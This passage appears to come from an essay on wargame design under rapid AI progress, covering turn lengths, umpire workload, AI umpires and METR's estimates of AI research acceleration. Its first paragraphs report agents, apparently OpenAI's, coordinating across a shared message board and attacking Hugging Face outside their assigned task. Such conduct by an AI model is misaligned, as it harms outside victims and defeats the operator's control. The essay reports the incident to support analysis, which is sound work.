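AI agents can also do a great deal within a single wargame turn. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. In the first few hours, more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages.

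That comes to about 14,000 messages and files a day over five days. If one move represented a day and the umpires had two hours to rule on it, they would have about half a second for each one. By comparison, Global 14B's umpires had 683 orders to handle in a move.

The comparison exaggerates the umpire's work, because most messages would not need a ruling. She could rule on all 1,200 agents together, as she might rule on a battalion without following each soldier. But OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, and the attack was outside the task it had given them. An umpire who ruled only on OpenAI's orders would have missed the attack.

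Reconstructing events afterwards was also difficult. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them extremely long. Some of the agents' activity was missing from their data. The investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Until then, people had believed only one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An umpire would therefore also have to decide how long the victim kept underestimating the attack.

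People are also starting to use many agents at once in ordinary work. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. On average, each researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day. A player who commanded that many agents could easily submit more orders than the umpires could read.

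Armed forces may also change their equipment during a turn. Orr (2022), in *The Fast Fashion War*, expects commanders to change drones by updating software and swapping parts, sometimes within days. He wants clear rules that designers revise between games, because players who can lobby the umpires will put less effort into their decisions. Revising rules between games works if equipment stays much the same throughout each game. If Red can fix its radar software during a game, the rules need to include the chance of a fix from the start.

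### Shorter turns, AI umpires and narrower questions

Designers could use shorter turns. If a time horizon doubles every four months, each turn would have to cover about five and a half weeks to keep growth per turn to at most a quarter. Three years would then take 28 turns. At the Naval War College's pace of two moves a day, those would take fourteen days to play, compared with three days for six turns.

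Variable turns take less time because umpires can skip quiet months and slow down for a crisis, but they have to notice the crisis early enough. The agents' main message board appeared on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. To give players a chance to prevent the attack, an umpire would have had to stop the clock before anyone outside the group of agents knew there was a problem. The players would also have realized something was wrong when the clock stopped.

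The one-turn delay from the Army discussion avoids some of this difficulty. If Blue's AI lets it act before Red can respond, Blue's orders can take effect a turn earlier, and nobody has to simulate every hour. The delay represents a difference in speed between the two sides, so it doesn't help when both sides' systems act too quickly for their commanders to follow. In that case, players could write standing instructions, such as disconnecting a network if more than ten machines fail, which the umpire could apply without consulting them.

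AI umpires could read far more messages than people can. But an AI umpire that rules without a rulebook is inconsistent, as Epstein found, and ruling on thousands of actions would produce more inconsistent rulings. METR's finding about philosophical arguments is also discouraging, since weighing open-ended arguments is a large part of an umpire's job. If the AI umpire is less capable than the AI player, it may reject a good plan for the same reason a person would. If both are the same model, the umpire may share the player's mistakes.

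A separate team can play the AI and decide what it does when its owner's orders are unclear or it starts to pursue another goal. This setup would have allowed for an attack nobody ordered. But five people cannot do the work of 1,200 agents or invent plans beyond human ability, so the designers would still have to give them extra time or information. If Blue and Red both use the same company's model, the team would have to play on both sides.

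These methods work better on narrower questions. Even if the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only about 4 per cent in a week. A game about a one-week attack on one network can therefore ignore progress between turns and use test results for that task. Its designers can hold the AI's effect on everything else constant. But the game then cannot show how a general system changes a whole war, which may be what the sponsor wanted to know.

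For longer games, designers can run the same scenario at several fixed growth rates, such as doubling every four months or every twelve months, just as they can test a cyber weapon at several fixed odds of success. But a fixed rate assumes that progress doesn't speed up or respond to players' actions, and there is recent evidence against that assumption.

Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

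To see what this could do to a game, suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for the first three turns, and progress then speeds up by one of METR's figures:

| Speed-up after the third turn | Growth over six turns |
|---|---|
| None | 35 times |
| 1.3 times | 60 times |
| 2 times | 210 times |
| 3 times | 1,250 times |

METR did not measure this speed-up in time horizons, so the table only illustrates how sensitive the game would be. A player who buys more computing power or limits the use of AI in research might also change the rate. The designers could write a rule for that but would have little evidence for its numbers.

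Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report was "missing too much". In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow progress later. Designers who want to cover the range of expert opinion should therefore include a game in which progress speeds up and then stalls.

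### The case for ordinary turns

Some of these problems would matter much less if AI's effects on the world lagged far behind its test scores. They may lag because armies have to buy a system, test it and train people to use it, and because a better plan does not make a ship sail faster or build a missile. On this view, six-month turns are short enough, and umpires can adjust their tables between turns as they would for any other new equipment.

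In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the best recent case that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using data that Google and OpenAI published on their staff's use of AI, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on test scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test-based estimates did.

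METR's own work supports part of his argument. In its 2025 paper, METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. It later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check, and few tasks in war come with such a check.

Agents can still be improving even when their horizons at 80 per cent success are short. iXBT reports that between March and the autumn of 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they asked the agents to do. The figures understate the progress if staff handed over harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if staff learned to avoid hopeless requests. An umpire also has to choose the success rate that fits the action. Blue might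 accept a 46 per cent chance for a search that it can repeat tomorrow, but not for an order that sends bombers over Red's radars.

Naam's figures concern what AI can do in real work, not how quickly organisations adopt it. AI companies adopt it very quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Armed forces may be much slower. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at the Army War College in 2019 that commanders wanted weapons they could see and use immediately, and that it was harder to interest them in untested AI.

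Physical limits are the strongest part of the case. Orr noted in May 2022 that the United States and its allies might need years to replace the munitions Ukraine had used in less than three months. An AI system might help design a better factory, but the factory would still take time to build. So a game about ships, missiles and ammunition can probably keep its ordinary turns if the war lasts a few months.

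That does not hold for actions taken entirely in software. The agents in July went from their first shared message to an attack in about three days, and nobody had to buy equipment or train a crew. A designer could therefore use six-month turns for forces and factories and short phases for attacks on networks.

Slow adoption would also reduce the effect of a wrong rating. Suppose Blue uses its AI for only two of the ten actions, and the other eight do have a 70 per cent chance of success. If the AI turns out to be no help, Blue's chance of winning falls from 65 to 54 per cent, instead of to 17. The umpire would then have to know which of Blue's units use the system, but a defence ministry can count those units more easily than anyone can measure how well the system plans a war.
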